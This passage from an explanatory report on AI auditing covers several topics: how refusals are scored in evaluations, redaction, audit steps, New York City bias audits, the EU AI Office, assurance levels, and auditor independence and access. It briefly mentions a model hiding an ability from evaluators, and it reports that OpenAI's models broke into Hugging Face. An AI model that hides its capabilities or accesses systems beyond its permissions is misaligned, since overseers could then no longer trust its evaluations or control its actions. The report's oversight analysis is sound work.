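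Scoring choices can have a similar effect. Astra sometimes refuses to attempt a dangerous task, so testers can't tell whether it could have completed the task. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI counted these refusals as successes. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, refuses 25 and fails 15, it scores 85% under this rule and 60% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one because it avoids mistaking unwillingness for inability. But a more capable model from another developer could get a lower score if that developer counted refusals as failures.

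GovAI recommends that developers report biological uplift in a standard format and link each capability threshold to a named response. It also wants them to evaluate trusted access programmes, which give selected users a model with fewer restrictions, because most evaluations have focused on ordinary public access. Developers could still invent better tests under a standard format if they also published the raw counts and the baseline, so that readers could recalculate the results on a common basis.

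Martino Lena makes a broader proposal, that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make judgement calls. Developers would state what they decided at each point and why, but would remain free to choose. This seems worth trying because it would separate decisions about which error to prefer from technical findings. It would be even more useful if developers recorded their choices before seeing the results.

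### Redaction and confidential access

The OpenAI dispute is a good argument for publishing more, because a small non-profit found a gap by comparing two public documents and didn't need the company's permission. Companies that build on a model also need details. A lender, for example, can't judge whether a bias test applies to its applicants without knowing what the test contained. Publishing also lets outside researchers look for mistakes that the developer's chosen reviewers missed.

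Some details are too dangerous to publish, however. Details of an unrepaired flaw, such as the exact prompts that got past a filter, would help attackers, and correct answers to questions about making a biological weapon could help someone make one. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test for later models. These reasons are much weaker for withholding the date of a test, the number of attempts or the role of the person who approved the result.

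Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping their training methods as trade secrets, because a competitor could save months by learning them. But if a safety claim depends on the training method, readers can't check the claim without knowing the method. In that case, the developer should either show the evidence to someone independent or rely less on the claim.

California and New York both allow developers to redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public records laws in both states, so the public gets no information directly from them. According to a California Assembly analysis, an amendment to SB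 53 removed the requirement to disclose assessments of these risks publicly and required confidential summaries instead.

Giving reviewers confidential access removes much of the reason for secrecy. A reviewer can read the full text, check whether the redacted passages support the conclusion, and publish a verdict without publishing the passages, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report. In the EU, the AI Office receives unredacted Model Reports unless national security law requires redactions. The European Commission's transparency rules also require officials who receive the documentation form to protect trade secrets, so developers have little commercial reason to withhold evidence from them.

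Someone still has to read these records. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and they worried that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. Readers with confidential access may also lack independence, and the public can't check their work. These readers can reduce this problem by publishing what they saw, what the developer withheld, and whether any hidden evidence was essential to their conclusion.

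## How auditors use and test the assessment

Auditors don't have time to recheck every record, even when they can read them all, so they use the written assessment to decide where to start. It lists the model versions and uses that the organisation considered, which gives the auditor a first draft of the audit's scope. It contains claims to test, such as an error rate of 0.5%. Its ratings show which models the organisation thinks are riskiest, and auditors usually take most of their sample from those.

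Auditors who sample only the top tier would miss any model rated too low. Suppose a bank has 540 models below the top tier and has underrated 5% of them. An auditor who picks 10 of the 540 at random has about a 40% chance of including at least one underrated model, and would have to pick about 45 to raise that to 90%. Auditors with less time can look for low-rated models with warning signs, such as a sharp rise in users. Auditors should also compare the model inventory with invoices from AI suppliers to find unlisted models.

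### The auditor's work in order

The auditor first settles the criteria, the standards the organisation has to meet. For the loan tool, these might be lending law, the lender's own model policy, and its limit of $100,000 a year in harm to applicants. The policy alone wouldn't be enough, since the lender could follow a bad policy perfectly. Brundage notes that no criteria for the most capable models are both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed, so an auditor of such a model's developer would have to assemble them from laws, standards and the developer's own promises. Like assessors, auditors should ideally write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results.

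Next, the auditor traces claims through the records in both directions. They work backwards from the tool's rating of 3 out of 5 to the raw test results to see whether the evidence supports the rating, then forwards from events to see whether the assessors left anything out. For example, the auditor could take 20 complaints from refused applicants and check whether the lender investigated each one and counted the errors it found.

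The auditor then repeats a sample of the tests. The lender's analyst found 100 wrongful recommendations to refuse in 20,000 past applications. If the auditor re-marks 1,000 of the other 19,900 and finds 10 errors, that suggests the analyst missed about 199 in all, which would put the true error rate at about 1.5% and the rating at 4. Rechecking only the 100 known errors would be quicker, but it would not find any that the analyst missed.

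Interviews help the auditor find out how people work when nobody is testing them. A loan officer may say they read every payslip, while the system's log shows they opened the documents in only 40 of their last 100 cases. The auditor should talk to officers without their manager present, and might also ask the analyst what they would have tested with another month.

The auditor writes up each problem as a finding, which explains what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what could result. One finding might be that the lender's policy requires tests on handwritten applications, but the approver let the analyst skip 600 of them, so the lender doesn't know how often the tool fails these applicants. The lender can review the draft and correct factual mistakes. Brundage wants auditors to keep a record of such responses, which seems important because a company could otherwise use this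 stage to soften the conclusions in private.

The auditor finishes by giving an opinion, which in financial auditing can have one of two strengths. Limited assurance means the auditor says only that nothing they saw suggests the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does much more work and says that the claim is right in all important respects. If a company withholds important evidence without a good reason, Brundage thinks auditors should count that against it. The opinion should also name the model version it covers and the conditions it depends on. An October opinion on the loan tool would lapse on November 3, when the developer installed its security update.

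### What each kind of audit can conclude

The lender could pass one kind of audit and fail another in the same week, because they cover different things:

| Kind of audit | What it covers | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The organisation's risk practices | The practices are rigorous and staff follow them | Whether a particular rating is right |
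| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The management system for AI | The organisation has a working process for handling AI risks | Whether any one model is safe |
| EU conformity assessment | One high-risk AI system | The system meets the AI Act's requirements | Risks from the same model in other products |
| New York City bias audit | One hiring or promotion tool | How often the tool favours people of each sex and race | Accuracy, and bias by age or disability |

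A bank's internal auditors check the validation process and don't repeat the validation. If they pulled the files on 40 validations and found that the reviewer raised no questions in 12 of them, they could conclude that the bank's "effective challenge" is weak without knowing whether any of the 12 models is wrong. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers who sign the EU's voluntary code must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance is the closest to internal audit. Internal auditors can examine the company all year, but Brundage considers them too close to it to give outsiders credible assurance.

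ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, published in 2023. To be certified, an organisation must have a procedure for assessing AI risks, consider effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification body checks that it does. The certification body's auditors may read the loan tool's assessment as an example of the procedure at work, but they don't certify that the tool's error rate is 0.5%. A customer who sees a certificate should check its scope, because it can cover only some of a company's departments.

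Brundage finds a similar pattern in information security. Leading AI developers hire conventional security auditors, whose methods are mature. But outside checks on AI-specific problems, such as how well a developer protects its model weights, are far less developed.

A conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act focuses more on the individual tool. Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit assessment, the provider carries out this check itself. A lender that built its own loan tool would be assessing its own work, so this is not an independent audit. Outside bodies are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems and products that already need outside approval. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

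These duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the loan tool and on August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The law that postponed them also lets the outside bodies submit a single application, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor examine certain automated hiring and promotion tools every year, and to publish a summary. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

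The central calculation is simple. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 male applicants and 300 of 1,000 female applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is their rate divided by that of the most selected group:

30% / 50% = 0.60

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has met the audit requirement and may keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

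The ratio also contains no information about whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose people at random would have a ratio of about 1. *Null Compliance* calls these exercises disparate impact audits instead of bias audits, because they measure one type of bias against a narrow set of groups, and that seems the more accurate name. (*Null Compliance* (2024) was an early study of how employers responded to the law.)

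Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from roughly the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

Missing data makes the published ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 400 more people applied in the example and nobody recorded their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 300 out of 1,400 and the ratio would fall to 0.43. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.00. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% under the less extreme assumption that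 the unknown applicants resembled the known ones. Even so, an auditor who leaves these people out and reports a single ratio claims more than the data can support.

The law lets auditors pool results from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. In one case they used scores from a random number generator, so the audit measured the generator rather than the tool. A lender planning a similar audit of its loan tool should insist that it use the lender's own applicants and approval cut-off.

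### Audits of the enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

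These are potential problems, not proven violations, but strictness alone doesn't explain a gap this large. The city's reviewers had a formal workbook for such checks but didn't use it, and they didn't consult the city's technology office.

Enforcement depended mostly on complaints, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, recount. A low number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. (Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.)

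The DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Relying on complaints misses employers who publish nothing, since few applicants would know that an audit was due. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities.

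The Comptroller has also audited governments' own use of AI. In 2023, auditors found that New York City had no effective framework for governing AI (City & State, 2023). They later examined four state agencies and concluded that staff were using AI with too little guidance, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). In a follow-up to the New York City audit, they found that the city had carried out only part of their 2023 recommendations by August 2026. City & State (2026) also mentions the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools.

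All of this is useful evidence about governance, but only testing can show whether a particular program works, such as the one state agencies use to monitor prisoners' phone calls.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how hard the auditor looked. AVERI, the non-profit that promotes audits of leading AI developers, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose:

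| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a little internal information | No glaring problems in the system examined; the auditor relies heavily on the company's word |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, unredacted safety cases, interviews across departments | Rests mainly on direct evidence; can catch negligence and cherry-picked results |
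| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, any decision or member of staff | Can catch most concealment |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, inspections at short notice | Should hold even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor |

Brundage estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Under the proposal, level 1 is the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report, which covered models earlier than Opus 4.6, counts as one of the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, Brundage thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

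The levels make it harder to pass off a short check as a thorough one. At level 1, an auditor might say that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could say they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure, though a newspaper might report both findings as "passed an audit".

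However, the levels describe what the auditors did and saw, and it is still an assumption that a level 2 audit catches many more faults than a level 1 audit. Brundage wants funders to measure audit quality, for example by checking whether auditors with the same evidence reach similar conclusions. That would help, but planting faults, as described earlier, would show more directly how many faults each level of audit catches.

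### The EU AI Office

Most auditors of frontier developers work by invitation, but since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require access to them, order corrections, and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers these powers article by article. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

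The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, who represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler took the requests as a sign that the office expects developers to have their documents ready. The answers are still the developer's own account. If the office used its power to test a model and compared the results with that account, that would be closer to an audit.

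The EU's AI Office also needs to find out about problems. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The office now has a complaints tool open to anyone, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for firms that build on a model, which an EU lender could use if its developer wouldn't supply the required documentation. Responsibility for high-risk systems, such as the lender's loan tool, will fall mostly to national authorities, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

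The office also relies on outside evaluators, since developers of systemic-risk models are supposed to involve them. It is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on July 15. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on October 21, describes an independent evaluator as one free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts generally liked the proposal but asked for clearer criteria on finance and management. The office says its views may still change.

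### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Financial influence is hard to avoid because assessment organisations now get most of their money from philanthropy and the developers they assess. Letting a developer choose and pay its auditor is practical because the audit can start quickly, the developer can pick someone it trusts with secrets, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage compares this to the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Making the fee independent of the result helps only a little, since the next contract may still depend on the result.

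The New York bias audits may show the same problem. One auditor gave passing results on various standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers with bad results may have dropped the tool or not published the audit. In the second case, the audits may have done some good that doesn't show up in the published results.

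A common safeguard limits how much of an auditor's income may come from a single client, typically to 10% or 15%. This is difficult in frontier AI because there are few clients. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each, and would need seven to get below 15%. Brundage suggests that the limit may have to be higher in frontier AI, or that auditors could take on other work. The proposal also includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit.

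Insurers could pay for audits instead of the company being audited. They are an attractive option because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer that has capped its payout at $500 million loses no more from a $50 billion catastrophe than from a $500 million one, so its interests match the public's only up to the cap. An industry levy avoids that problem and could be small. For example, 0.01% of $10 billion in revenue is $1 million, roughly the price of one level 2 audit. Brundage did not yet recommend any of these funding arrangements, because there was little evidence on how well they work, but wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

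Who chooses the auditor seems to matter more than who pays. If developers paid into a fund and an independent body assigned the auditors, an auditor would gain nothing by pleasing the developer. However, it would be difficult to find enough auditors. In January, Brundage estimated that probably a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier safety evaluation. With such a small pool, the body might have to send a biosecurity specialist to examine cyberattacks. Letting the lead auditor bring in subcontractors would help.

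Even an auditor who takes no money from a developer can depend on it, because the developer decides whether to grant access next time. A legal right of access solves this problem, which a levy leaves in place. Among the bodies discussed here, the AI Office has the clearest such right.

### How much access is enough

The answer depends on the claim. For an auditor of the language model in the loan tool, the minimum might be:

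- To check that the public version refuses most requests for help with cyberattacks, an ordinary account and enough queries.
- To check that the model couldn't help much even if its safeguards failed, a version without them.
- To check that the model isn't hiding an ability, access to its internal workings, and perhaps permission to train it further.
- To check that the developer has no more dangerous model in use, records of its computing power and interviews with its staff.

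Developers object that every extra person with access could leak trade secrets or the model's weights. This concern is fair for the third item but much weaker for the first two. Auditors can work on the developer's premises, use its monitored laptops, or divide the job so that nobody sees everything. Some technical methods also let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one of these methods, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

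Deep access is also of little use if it covers the wrong part of the system. An auditor could study a model's weights for months without learning that its filters were off on the contractors' platform. Auditors also need a way to confirm that the version they tested is the one customers get, such as comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the two. Otherwise, a developer could switch to a cheaper or less restricted version the following week, perhaps with no intention to deceive, and the audit would no longer describe the model customers use.
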